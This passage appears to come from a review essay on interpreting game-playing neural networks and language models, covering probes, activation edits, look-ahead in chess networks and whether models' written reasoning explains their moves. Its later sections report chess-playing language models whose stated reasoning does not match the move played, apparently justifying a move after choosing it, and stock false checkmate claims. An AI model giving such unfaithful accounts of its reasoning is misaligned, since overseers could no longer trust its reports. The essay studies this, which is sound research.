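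The models may prefer "hold on" too strongly in this role for the edit to overturn it. Without the edit, all four recommended that this lever holder hold on in every type of scenario, including those where the character had seen the traveller cross and should have let go. Majumdar and colleagues point out that the recommendation did vary between characters, so the models could give other answers, but the preference could still be strong in this one role. The statistical bounds also do not rule out an effect on action. At 95% confidence, the largest improvement in action accuracy could be as high as 18.7 percentage points, compared with 22.9 for belief.

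### Why the results differ

The studies changed different things and measured different outputs.

| Study | Change | Place | Output measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, Othello | Board directions, strength tuned for each sample | All 8 layers | Every move above 1% |
| Chawla and colleagues, Othello variants | Board directions, one fixed strength | All 8 layers | The most probable moves |
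| Balogh and Jelasity, chess | Opponent's moves; no edits to activations | Probe at the last of 12 layers | Whether the top move is legal |
| Majumdar and colleagues, gridworld | Belief direction, ten standard deviations | 56 selected attention heads | A yes-or-no answer |

The choice of game probably explains part of the difference. Othello-GPT learned from random games, so its task was close to listing the legal moves, which follow directly from the board. A network trained on human chess games also has to predict which legal move a person would choose. This can't be the full explanation, since Balogh and Jelasity found the same weak link between decoded boards and moves in networks trained on random chess games. For general-purpose models answering questions about a gridworld, training has done much less to encourage a connection between a character's belief and its next action.

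Whether an edit works can depend on the layer where it is made. In the network that learned Othello and NoMidFlip, the vector for the alternative game had a clear effect at the fifth layer and little effect elsewhere. In the network that learned Othello and DelFlank, the corresponding vector had a strong effect at the second and third layers and essentially none at the fifth. A researcher who tried only the fifth layer in that network would have wrongly concluded that the signal did not matter.

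The Othello test can also detect smaller effects than the gridworld test. In the Othello test, an edit that raises a move's probability from 0.5% to 1.5% adds it to the list of predicted moves. In the gridworld test, an edit that raises the probability of "release the lever" from 2% to 40% counts as no change, because the answer is still "hold on". Reporting the change in probability would make the gridworld result much more informative.

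Given these differences, the findings are compatible. The Othello edits show that the encoded board can affect which moves a network predicts across many positions. They don't show that the network is sound, and nobody in these Othello studies searched for its worst failures as Balogh and Jelasity did in chess. A network can use its encoded board on most moves and still break the rules when that board is wrong or when some other process overrides it.

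### Two ways to misread an edit

An edit may change the predicted moves only because it pushes activations beyond their normal range. Suppose an activation u records who owns d5, with 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and a later layer adds max(0, u − 2) to the score for d2. In real games u never exceeds 1, so this layer adds nothing and d5 plays no part in the choice of d2. An edit that raises u to 6 adds 4 to the score, and the network starts to predict d2.

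The risk grows with the size of the edit and the number of places edited. Chawla and colleagues warn that editing all eight layers at once may intervene too much. *CARD* makes 56 shifts of ten standard deviations together, and each is extreme for a single attention head. It helps to compare the edited activations with the values that occur in real games and to look for the smallest edit that changes the output. An output that matches the full set of legal moves on the edited board is also better evidence than a change in one move, because a crude edit is unlikely to add d2 and f3, remove c5 and leave c3 and e3 in place.

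When an edit doesn't change the agent's moves, the researcher may have edited the wrong direction. Suppose the network encodes the owner of d5 along two directions but uses only one to choose moves. A probe trained on the true board can find either direction. If it finds the unused one, an edit along it will change the decoded state but not the moves, even though the network does use the owner of d5. The network might also use both directions, in which case the unedited one could compensate for the edit.

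The probes in *CARD* may have this problem. According to its method description, *CARD* showed each model a true statement about what the character saw and the statement's negation, and trained the probe to tell the two apart. The probe may therefore have found a direction for "this statement is true" instead of one for "the character saw the traveller". An edit along such a direction could change answers to questions about belief without changing the encoded belief. *CARD* ran a control with shuffled labels, but this can't rule out that the probe detects truth, because truth is a real feature of the statements and a probe trained on random labels would not find it.

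### Exchanging activations between games

Interchange interventions avoid some of these problems by taking the new values from a real game. They belong to causal abstraction, an approach that tests whether a network works like a simpler causal model. For Othello, the simpler model might track the board and then apply the rules to find the legal moves. The researcher makes the same change in the simpler model and the network, then checks whether their outputs match.

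To test d5, the researcher runs the network on two games: the single move d3, which leaves a black disc on d5, and the sequence d3, c5, b6, which leaves a white disc there. White moves next in both. The researcher then identifies the part of the activations that supposedly encodes d5, copies its values from the second game into the first and lets the network continue. In the simple model, copying the contents of d5 in the same way makes c3, d2, e3 and f3 the legal moves, so the network should now predict those moves.

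If d5 is black in both games, copying that part should leave the moves unchanged, however much the other squares differ. If the moves do change, the copied part encodes more than who owns d5. The test is repeated over many pairs of games, and the score is the share of pairs in which the network's moves match the simple model's.

Edits along a probe's direction usually meet a weaker standard, since they test only whether pushing in a chosen direction has the intended effect. An interchange also tests whether the values that the network produces in real games have that effect, and whether the copied part carries any other information. It doesn't fully remove the problem of range, because each copied value is normal in its own game but the combination may not be. In this example, the combination encodes a board that no game can reach.

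The researcher still has to know which part of the activations to copy. Distributed alignment search, which Majumdar and colleagues contrast with their own fixed probe directions, uses gradients to look for a rotation of the activations that isolates the variable. A search this flexible can find a part that controls the output without encoding the state. A part that stored only "d2 and f3 are legal" would pass the test above. It would fail in other positions, where a white disc on d5 makes different moves legal, so the researcher needs to test the chosen part on games not used in the search.

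An interchange can also test why the model made a single move. Suppose the chess model that plays Ra4 through its own pawn on a2 handles that pawn correctly in another game. A researcher can copy the part of the model's internal state that encodes a2 from that game into the failing one. If Ra4 then becomes improbable, and copying the part for an unrelated square makes no difference, that is good evidence that the model played Ra4 because it no longer represented the pawn.

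## If the state is right, what else decides the move?

In one chess position, White can checkmate by capturing on h7 with the queen. Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, includes a neural network that receives the contents of every square as input. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that one such network gave the checkmate a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for a different queen capture. They trace this split to too much weight on the defensive role of White's pawn on g2. This is a single case, and they suggest only that such overweighting may be a source of the network's blind spots. Still, even an accurate description of the board would not explain why the network gave the pawn capture a higher probability than checkmate.

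Explaining an agent's move requires both the state it perceives and its decision rule, because different rules can produce different moves from the same state. Suppose an agent in a maze correctly perceives a gold coin one step to its left, five silver coins three steps to its right, and the exit one step up. Whether it moves left, right, or up depends on its decision rule.

| Decision rule | Move |
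|---|---|
| Collect the most coins, looking three steps ahead | RIGHT |
| Collect the most coins, looking one step ahead | LEFT |
| Collect the most value, counting gold as ten silver, looking three steps ahead | LEFT |
| Leave as soon as possible | UP |
| Answer RIGHT out of habit | RIGHT |

The explanation "It went right because it saw five coins there" is true of the agent in the first row. The agent in the last row also saw the coins and went right, but the coins did not affect its choice. One of the two agents that went left did so because it looked only one step ahead, and the other because it values gold.

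Some networks take part of their decision rule as an input. Maia, a chess network that plays without search, has a skill setting. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) measures how much switching off each attention head in turn changes a move's score, and reports that higher settings draw on deeper layers, while the weights stay fixed. If Maia plays different moves in the same position at two settings, the position can't explain the difference, although the deeper layers may also work out more about the position.

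### Good beliefs and poor moves

Sobotka and colleagues tried to measure how much language models lose between belief and action. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b on three kinds of game. The first was their enlarged Kuhn poker. The second was The Chameleon, in which all players but one know a secret word, every player gives a one-word clue, and they then vote on who doesn't know the word. The third was a set of matrix games, in which two players choose A or B at the same time and a table gives their points. The opponent in these games chose A with a fixed probability that the model had to infer from earlier rounds.

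The team used linear probes to decode the model's beliefs at the point where it chose its action, and separately asked it the same questions in words. The decoded beliefs were more accurate than its answers in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon. The team could not use an ordinary linear probe for that word, so they compared the activations with the model's own representations of the candidate words.

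To find out what these beliefs were worth, the team calculated the best response to them in the matrix games. If b(a′) is the believed probability that the opponent plays a′, and u(a, a′) is the agent's payoff, the best response is the action a with the highest value of

Σ b(a′) · u(a, a′)

Suppose an agent that plays A earns 8 points if its opponent plays A and 2 if its opponent plays B, while playing B earns it 4 and 5 points respectively. If the agent believes the opponent will play A with probability 0.7, it should expect 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 points from A and 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.3 from B, so its best response is A. If the belief is right and the agent plays A only 60% of the time, it averages 5.44 points, which is 0.76 less than if it always played A.

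Acting on the decoded beliefs in this way would have raised the models' expected payoffs in about 95% of the games. This figure compares the best response with the model's whole distribution over actions, so it is not a rate of bad moves. In the example, the best response has a higher expected payoff than an agent that plays B, whether the agent does so 40% of the time or 1% of the time. With two actions, the 95% therefore mostly shows how often the decoded belief pointed to the better action.

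Two other results better show the size of the gap. For Llama, best responses to the decoded beliefs achieved 96.2% of the possible improvement over the model's own play. Llama itself covered only 34.4% of the distance between random and optimal play, as would an agent that chose the better action 67% of the time in every game. Scoring each model by its single most probable action led to the same conclusion.

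The gap is real, but it may not be specifically a failure to use beliefs. The team drew the payoffs at random, and in half of all such games one action earns more points whatever the opponent does. This is true of the example prompt that Sobotka and colleagues print, where B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points and A earns 4.2 or 4.4. A model that plays A there has failed to compare the four payoffs, whatever it believes about the opponent. Reporting the gap separately for games in which the best action depends on the belief would show how much of the gap comes from failing to use beliefs.

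### A preference for the letter A

Part of Llama's decision rule was a preference for the letter A, which has nothing to do with the game. When the best response to the decoded belief was A, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9. When the best response was B, B's probability was much lower and varied widely. To check whether Llama was favoring whichever action came first in the prompt, Sobotka and colleagues switched the order, and the extra probability stayed with the letter A.

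This bias can make a state explanation look right when it is false. Suppose the model expects the opponent to play A, A is the best response, and the model plays A. The move fits the belief, but the model might have played A even if it had held the opposite belief. Its choices when B is the best response are much more informative.

The team also found that models could choose good moves without a good belief about the opponent. In one test, the opponent was one of two types with different payoff tables. To identify the type, the model had to work out the equilibrium for each table and compare it with the opponent's past moves. The type was harder to decode here than in simpler versions of the task, yet Llama chose the best response to the true type 94% of the time, and Qwen3 did so 86% of the time, more often than in the simpler versions. The explanation "It chose A because it took the opponent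 to be the second type" would fit most of these moves, but Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have chosen directly from the payoffs and past moves, without representing the type at all.

### Does the model have access to a decoded belief?

To test whether the beliefs affect the actions, the team added the probe's weights to the model's activations to push it towards a different belief. They then compared the resulting action probabilities with those the model gave when the new belief was actually true. In the matrix games, the push brought the two closer together in about 70% of trials, where chance would give 50%. For gpt-oss-20b in poker, it did so in only about 50%. Writing the belief into the prompt changed the models' actions much more, but did not consistently improve their payoffs.

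A critic could say that the team edited the wrong direction, as may have happened in *CARD*. The probe's direction may be only one part of the representation the model uses to choose its action.

Sobotka and colleagues give three replies. First, by their definition of an internal belief, a model that ignores the probe's estimate and acts on something else already shows a gap between belief and action. Second, the model can access the estimate, because every component that reads a transformer's activations begins with a linear operation, much as the probe does. Third, the payoff comparison doesn't edit the model, so its result holds whatever the probe's direction does inside the model. The comparison also gave the same result for beliefs that the model stated in words.

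The second reply seems too quick to me. A component could read the belief if it had the right weights, but its weights are fixed, and nothing guarantees that any component has them. The researchers trained their probe for the matrix games on thousands of games with the true answers supplied. The model's components had no such training for this task. A probe trained directly on the past moves and payoffs was also nearly as good at recovering the opponent's strategy, which is close to a simple count of past moves. The decoded belief in the payoff test may therefore be little more than a record of those moves that nothing in the model had turned into a forecast. (For the equilibrium and the opponent's type, the same comparison stayed near chance, so the activations do carry more than the raw input there.)

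The beliefs the model stated in words are better evidence because it produced them itself, although in answer to a separate question. On either reading, the model had good information and played badly. But the experiments support only the claim that "its activations contained evidence that the opponent would play A", not the stronger claim that "it believed the opponent would play A and failed to act on it".

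The gap is smaller in some newer models. The team could not probe GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, because their developers don't release the activations, but it could test their stated beliefs. Best responses to those beliefs would have raised GPT-5.4 mini's payoff in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three. GPT-5.4 mini also had a bias towards the letter B. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote out their reasoning before answering, mostly lacked such a bias and usually stated more accurate beliefs. The team saw Claude Sonnet 4.6 write in its reasoning what it expected the opponent to do, so the belief was part of the text it used to choose its move.

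### Looking ahead in chess

A decision rule can also involve positions that haven't been reached yet. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looks for such a rule in the neural network of the chess engine Leela. The full engine searches through possible continuations, but the paper studies the network without that search. The network produces its move in a single pass through 15 layers, with a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

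In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though neither the knight nor the pawn goes there. To test this, the team paired each puzzle with a slightly altered version, for instance one with a piece removed. They chose alterations that greatly affected Leela's move but hardly affected a weaker network's, so that the difference would depend on something subtler than a rule of thumb. Then they copied the activations for one square from the altered position into the original and measured the effect on the correct first move.

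They measured it in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the move. The last column shows what each effect would do to a move that started at 50%.

| Change to the network | Fall in log odds | Probability after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the target square of the player's next move but one, layer 10 | 1.88 on average | 13% |
| Copy the most influential of the 61 other squares, layer 10 | 0.55 on average | 37% |
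| Remove one link from that target square to the first move's target square | Over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles | Below 18% |

The second row leaves out the square the team altered and the target square of the first move, since both should matter anyway. The link in the last row is one number in one attention head, and removing it had a much larger effect than removing the other 4,095 numbers in that head together. In the example, the link carries information from h4, where the rook will end up, to g6, where the knight is about to go.

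The team also blocked the routes the network could use to compute what the piece would do after reaching its future square. This reduced the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. A probe identified the future target square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

This is strong evidence that Leela's move depends on a future position in these puzzles. The result may not hold in ordinary play, because Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved and the weaker network failed, and they make no claim about other positions. They also followed only the best line of play, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives.

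*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined that question using 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two good first moves about equal probability. Disturbing the activations for the square of a later move in one line often made the first move of the other line more probable, as one would expect if the network weighs both lines. Cruz also found traces of the seventh move of a sequence, counting both players' moves, though the probes decoded it poorly. The mechanism varied with the position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had identified mattered most in puzzles where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, as in the knight sacrifice.

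Cruz concedes that these methods can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network could represent h4 because it has learned that a certain arrangement of pieces usually leads to mate there, without working through the moves. Cruz proposes testing such networks on chess with slightly different rules, where relying on familiar patterns would lead to wrong answers. Whether the network is planning or matching patterns, an explanation of the knight move has to mention the mate on h4, which a description of the current board does not include.

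Similar evidence exists outside chess. Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto marked squares. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, cite that work as evidence that networks can learn algorithms that affect their behavior, then ask whether such an algorithm always determines what the network does.

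### Finding the right move and playing another

Sandmann and colleagues studied how Leela's move preferences develop by applying the network's final output stage to the activations of earlier layers. This shows which move the network would choose if its later layers added nothing. In thousands of puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output.

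They repeated the look-ahead tests on 8,648 of them and got similar results, with somewhat smaller effects. In one forgotten puzzle, removing the single link described above cut the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. So information about the winning continuation still affected the output, but something else outweighed it.

In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. In the larger set of forgotten puzzles, the network chose a quiet move instead of the correct one 68.3% of the time. The network also has a second output that estimates the chance of winning. When the team applied this output to the positions after each move, the estimate was higher for the correct move than for the chosen one in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles.

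Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned a preference for safe play. They calculated a direction in the activations that lowers the weight the network gives to reducing the opponent's threats, then shifted the second-to-last layer's activations along it. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The share of puzzles solved in the general set rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, much more than with shifts in random directions.

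The experiment shows that changing an evaluation can change the move while the board stays the same. It is weaker evidence that caution suppressed each forgotten solution. With the same push, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, and it failed 129 that it had previously got right. The push seems to make the network bolder in general, which helps on these puzzles because the winning move is so often a sacrifice. The team acknowledges that it has not described how the network implements the preference.

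In many forgotten puzzles, the obvious state explanation for such a failure, that the agent played the quiet move because it missed the mate, is probably wrong. An observer who sees only the move could not know this.

### Local rules in Othello

An agent need not use a single procedure to turn a board into moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier study, *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024), found neurons in Othello-GPT that respond to simple conditions. One neuron responds when someone has just played a4 and both b4 and c4 are occupied, and it marks b4, c4 and d4 as the opponent's. Other neurons respond to specific lines of discs that make specific moves legal.

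Singh and colleagues automated the search for such neurons. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how active the neuron would be. The questions might be whether c0 is empty, whether d1 holds an opponent's disc and whether e2 holds the player's own (their rows start at zero). Trees with at most four questions in a row explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the layer they numbered 5. When the team replaced the activity of these well-predicted neurons with the trees' predictions, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the neurons instead made its predictions much worse.

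The team then tested individual rules. A move to h3, for example, can be legal because of a line of discs along a diagonal or along a row. If certain neurons detect the diagonal, switching them off should make h3 less probable when the diagonal makes it legal, but not when the row does. The table gives the averages over all 60 squares a player can choose.

| Effect of switching off the neurons | Move legal by the tested line | Move legal by another line |
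|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's probability | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Cases where the probability fell below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% |
| Cases where it fell below 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% |

The abstract describes the effect as about five to ten times stronger for the tested line. That fits the results on the strictest measure when the team left out squares near the centre, which were 7.7% against 0.76%. The average fall in probability was only about twice as large for the tested line. The neurons contribute to the rules that the trees describe, but the move usually kept more than a tenth of its probability without them. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of predicting the same moves.

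With these findings, one can say that neurons for a particular diagonal raised the probability of h3, which is a more exact explanation than "it took h3 to be legal". But the findings can't explain a choice of h3 over another legal move, because Othello-GPT learned from random games and gives all legal moves roughly equal probability. If a program then draws one of those moves at random, the board explains why h3 was a candidate but not why it was drawn.

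### Completing the explanation

A complete state explanation needs a decision rule that predicts the agent's moves from the decoded state better than rival rules do. The rivals should include rules that ignore the state, such as habits and letter preferences. Researchers should also compare the rules on games they did not use when choosing the rules.

Suppose an agent plays 100 matrix games. Its decoded belief favours A in 50 of them, and it plays A in 46 of those. The belief favours B in the other 50, but the agent plays B in only 20. Three rules might describe its choices, each with probabilities set to match these frequencies. A lower log loss means a better fit.

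| Rule | Moves predicted correctly | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Play the best response to the belief, with occasional random errors | 66 | 0.64 |
| Usually play A, whatever the belief | 76 | 0.55 |
| Usually play A, but less often when the belief favours B | 76 | 0.48 |

The rule based only on the agent's belief predicts worst, even though the agent follows its belief in two thirds of the games. A rule based only on a preference for A does better. The best rule combines the two, so the explanation needs both the belief and the bias. If the combined rule still predicted best in new games, and the agent still preferred whichever action was labelled A after the researchers swapped the labels, that rule would be a good candidate for the one the agent actually uses.

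It would also show that a state explanation can be much better for one move than for another. The agent plays A 92% of the time when the belief favours A, but it also plays A 60% of the time when the belief favours B. Saying that it played A because of what it expected the opponent to do therefore explains rather little, since it would probably have played A anyway. The belief explains a great deal when the agent plays B, because it plays B 40% of the time when the belief favours B and only 8% of the time otherwise.

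## Do agents' own accounts of the position match their moves?

A language model can describe the position as it perceives it, which seems to save an observer from having to infer this from its moves. Suppose a model playing chess moves its rook from d1 to d8 and states that nothing defends d8. Anyone can check that statement against the board, but the check doesn't show whether the model moved the rook for that reason. The model may have moved it because it wrongly believed d8 was undefended, or it may have been right about d8 and moved for another reason.

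### Before, after or alongside the move

Each word a language model produces depends on the words before it, so reasoning that the model writes before a move becomes part of the input that produces the move. That reasoning can affect the move, but it may not.

An explanation written after the move can't have caused it. The model may still explain the move accurately if it draws on the same information about the board that it used to choose the move. But it can also see the move in the text and make up a plausible reason for it.

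Some researchers instead ask the model to state a belief on every turn, such as a probability for each piece that might be secretly important. If the model gives its belief and its move in one response, the stated belief can affect the move only if it comes first. Stated probabilities are easier to score than free text because researchers can compare them with the hidden state.

### Guessing the move from the explanation

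Parfenova's test assumes that if an explanation contains the reasons for one particular move, a reader who also sees the board should be able to work out which move it was. GPT-4.1-mini wrote explanations for the 200 endgame puzzles in three styles: brief, step-by-step calculation, and teaching. Only about half of the moves it played were legal, and 8% matched the solution.

Each guessing model saw the board and the explanation, with direct mentions of the move masked. The ranges below cover the three styles.

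| Guessing model | Guessed the move played | Guessed the correct move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 38–40% | 6–9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7–8% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6–10% | 1–2% |

All three models recovered the played move more often than the correct one. This is almost unavoidable when the explaining model usually plays a wrong move, because text that points clearly to a wrong move can't also point to the right one.

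The high figures in the first row, 38–40%, come from GPT-4.1-mini guessing its own moves. It might have picked many of the same moves from the board without the explanation. Parfenova tested only Llama and Qwen with the board alone, on 50 of the puzzles, so GPT-4.1-mini's figures have no board-only baseline. The next table shows how often Llama and Qwen recovered the played move.

| What the guessing model saw | Llama | Qwen |
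|---|---|---|
| Board only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Explanation only | 0% | 0% |
| Board and masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Board and more heavily masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.7% |
| Board and an explanation from another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Board and unmasked explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

The masked explanation added 2.6 percentage points for Llama and 1.3 for Qwen, and neither gain was statistically distinguishable from zero. The unmasked text mostly conveyed the move itself, in chess notation.

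The test was too small to rule out that the reasons helped modestly. Both models often failed to return any move, and each failure counted as a wrong guess. When Llama returned a move, it was right 9% of the time with the board alone (7 of 76) and 17% of the time with the masked text (11 of 65).

Masking can also remove too little or too much. The lighter mask left words such as "promotion" in 57% of a sample of explanations, and if only one pawn can promote, that word practically names the move. The heavier mask removed such words along with the names of squares, but without "d8", a state explanation such as "nothing defends d8" no longer identifies the undefended square. The heavier mask therefore removes some of the statements that would be most useful for judging what the model took the position to be.

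When an explanation mentioned an idea typical of the ending, the played move was easier to guess but hardly more likely to be correct. In pawn endings, GPT-4.1-mini recovered the move from 55% of the explanations that mentioned such an idea, for example promotion, and from 26% of the others. The moves were correct in 14% and 11% of cases, respectively. In rook endings, it recovered the move from 52% of the explanations with a typical idea and 40% of those without one, and the moves were correct in 9% and 14% of cases, respectively.

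### Why a successful guess doesn't reveal the cause

A model that advances its king in every endgame out of habit might play its king to e6 and then write that the king had to get in front of the pawn. If only one move does that, every competent reader will guess the move, although the pawn played no part in the choice. Another model might truthfully write that it wanted its king nearer the centre. If three king moves would do that, a reader who picks among them at random will be right a third of the time. The move is easier to guess from the false account than from the true one because guessing depends on how many moves the stated reason leaves open.

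Recoverability also depends on the reader, because it measures what the text conveys to that reader. From the same 200 puzzles, GPT-4.1-mini recovered about five times as many moves as Llama, even though whatever produced those moves was the same in both tests.

A further experiment measured how reading an explanation affects a model's choice of move. Qwen2.5-32B assigned a probability to every legal move in 50 puzzles, with and without an explanation from GPT-4.1-mini, which was sometimes written for a different puzzle. When a brief explanation from another puzzle was added, the correct move ranked among the top three in 26% of cases, down from 42%. Adding a calculation from another puzzle lowered the share from 40% to 22%, and adding a teaching explanation from another puzzle lowered it from 36% to 30%.

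So text that precedes a move can change it, even when the text describes another board. This evidence is causal, but it comes from Qwen reading an explanation it did not write, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4.1-mini's own words influenced its moves.

### When training separates the reasoning from the move

Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, studied the reasoning a model writes before it moves. They taught chess to Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, in two stages. In the first, the model imitated examples. The main examples in the Best Move version gave a board and the best move, with no reasoning. Those in the Best Line version gave the best play for both sides over the next four to six moves, counting each player's moves separately, and ended with the resulting change in an engine's evaluation.

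In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote out its reasoning and then an answer. Training rewarded correct answers but not true statements in the reasoning. Both versions became much better at chess. When asked for a move, the Best Move model gave a legal one 98% of the time and the Best Line model 93%.

To measure faithfulness, the team had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, read the responses to 400 positions and score from 1 to 10 how well the final move agreed with the reasoning. It also scored how effective and how efficient the reasoning was. The tables give the average of the three scores, along with the share of moves mentioned in the reasoning that were legal, a rough measure of whether the reasoning matched the board.

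| Main training examples | Average reasoning score, before → after reinforcement learning | Mentioned moves that were legal, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Best Move | 5.0 → 2.2 | 48% → 83% |
| Best Line | 4.9 → 5.1 | 48% → 88% |
| Best Move, then Best Line | 5.1 → 4.8 | 47% → 90% |
| None (the original model) | 6.3 | 12% |

In one response, the Best Move model wrote about moving the king to f2 and making the rooks more active. It then moved a pawn from b2 to b3, which appears nowhere in its reasoning. The judge gave this response 1 out of 10 for faithfulness. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the model may have become good at choosing moves directly while remaining poor at reasoning in words, so that the text was an attempt to justify a choice it had already made.

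An average of 2.2 implies poor faithfulness, because the other two scores can't be below 1 and so faithfulness can't have averaged much above 4.6. The average for Best Line is less informative, though the team reports that models trained on lines of play mostly stayed faithful. In smaller runs, the Best Line average also fell during reinforcement learning, from 4.2 to 2.4 with Best Line examples alone and from 4.7 to 3.1 with a mixture. We can't tell from the averages how much of this was a loss of faithfulness, but the declines make it doubtful that training on lines of play reliably protects a model's reasoning. All these results also come from one base model.

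The judge's faithfulness scores agreed only partly with those of two of the researchers, who scored samples of the responses without knowing which model had written them. The correlations were 0.68 and 0.43.

Even a perfect judge of this kind would measure only whether the reasoning agrees with the move. Disagreement is strong evidence against the stated reasons, since an argument for moving the king can't explain a pawn move. Agreement is much weaker evidence for them, because a model that would have played the same move without any reasoning can still write an argument for it.

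The last column of the table shows that reasoning can be true to the board without agreeing with the move. Reinforcement learning made the Best Move model's remarks about possible moves far more accurate, but its reasoning score collapsed. The original model had the best reasoning score of the four, although only 12% of the moves it mentioned were legal. The team had told the judge to ignore factual accuracy. An observer who checked only whether the reasoning was true to the board would trust the Best Move model more after reinforcement learning, even though its reasoning no longer explained its moves.

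### Replacing the scratchpad

A more direct way to test whether a move depends on the reasoning before it is to replace that reasoning and let the model continue. *The Weight of Silence* does this with a chess model, built on Qwen3-14B, that does part of its reasoning without writing it out. The model first learned to write five sections before its move, on king safety, checks, captures, threats and improvements. Further training replaced the first two sections with four "thoughts", each a list of numbers that the model computes and feeds back to itself as input instead of turning it into a word. Many researchers regard such thoughts as a scratchpad that the model uses as it works.

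Reinforcement learning then penalized illegal moves and false claims of checkmate. The experiment changed the four thoughts in several ways, before and after this stage, and counted legal moves in 100 positions.

| Change to the four thoughts | Legal moves before reinforcement learning | Legal moves after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 58% |
| One average vector, the same for every board | 48% | 58% |
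| Random vectors of the usual length | 48% | 60% |
| Removed | 44% | 57% |
| Removed, with filler in their place | 39% | 53% |
| Replaced with zeros | 1% | 9% |

Replacing the thoughts with random numbers did not harm the model's ability to find a legal move, so that ability did not depend on what the thoughts contained. Their content also rarely affected which move it chose. After reinforcement learning, the model played the same move with random thoughts as with its own in 91% of positions. A repeat on 1,000 positions with the final model again found no detectable effect from substituting the average vector or random ones, but removing the thoughts caused a small but real drop in performance.

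The model had never received an input of zeros in training, so the collapse with zeros probably shows only that such an input disrupts it, not that the thoughts matter. The same problem affects edits that push a network's activations beyond their normal range.

Substituting the average vector was a mild test, because the model's thought vectors were already nearly the same for every board, with a cosine of about 0.99 between boards. Two vectors that similar can still differ by about 14% of their length, and that difference could carry some information about the position. The random vectors would have destroyed that information too, yet the model played as before.

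The paper concludes that silent reasoning helps mainly by shaping the model's weights during training, not by serving as a scratchpad that the model reads during play. The experiment does not fully support the first half of this conclusion, because the model still wrote its sections on captures, threats and improvements in words before it moved, and the experiment left those unchanged. The decision could have depended on them. The model also chose the engine's favourite move only 9–10% of the time at every stage of training, so there was little good chess reasoning for the silent thoughts to contain. A stronger player might use them differently. Each version of the model came from a single training run.

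The written sections give some reason for doubt. Before reinforcement learning, the model often output false claims of checkmate, justified in almost the same words whatever the position. These false explanations had an average similarity of 0.68 to one another, compared with 0.27 for ordinary explanations of different moves. Two of them attribute the checkmate to a "perpetual check" by a white rook, on e7 in one game and on h7 in the other. Each rook is on the square named, but neither attacks the black king. In both cases, the model had put the rook's correct square into a stock sentence that had little to do with the position.

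### A model that plays well and explains itself

The explanations considered so far came from weak players, so their faults might reflect poor chess. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) presents a much stronger player, QUEEN, which connects the neural network of the chess engine Leela to a small language model that learns to read Leela's activations. QUEEN was first trained to answer questions about the board, and its explanations were then improved over seven rounds. In each round, QUEEN explained the positions that would follow its three most promising moves, another language model merged these explanations into one for the current position, and QUEEN learned to produce the merged version directly.

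The team compared QUEEN with much larger general-purpose models. Each rating comes from 32 games and uses the Lichess scale, on which the median grandmaster has 2730. The middle columns cover 1,000 positions from human games. A mistake is a move that lowers the expected win rate by at least 10%. GPT-5.6-Sol scored coherence from 1 to 5.

| Model | Rating | First move not a mistake | No mistake in the whole predicted line | Conceptual coherence |
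|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 97.1% | 66.6% | 2.76 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2201 | 89.0% | 63.0% | 3.30 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 | 86.8% | 61.5% | 3.61 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 | 73.6% | 47.1% | 2.94 |

QUEEN chose the best moves but scored lowest of these four for conceptual coherence. Hallucinations, such as describing a fork that isn't on the board, lower this score, but so does misusing a chess concept or misstating a move's purpose. The score therefore doesn't show how often QUEEN describes a position that doesn't exist. GPT-5.6-Sol also judged all the explanations, including its own, which it scored highest.

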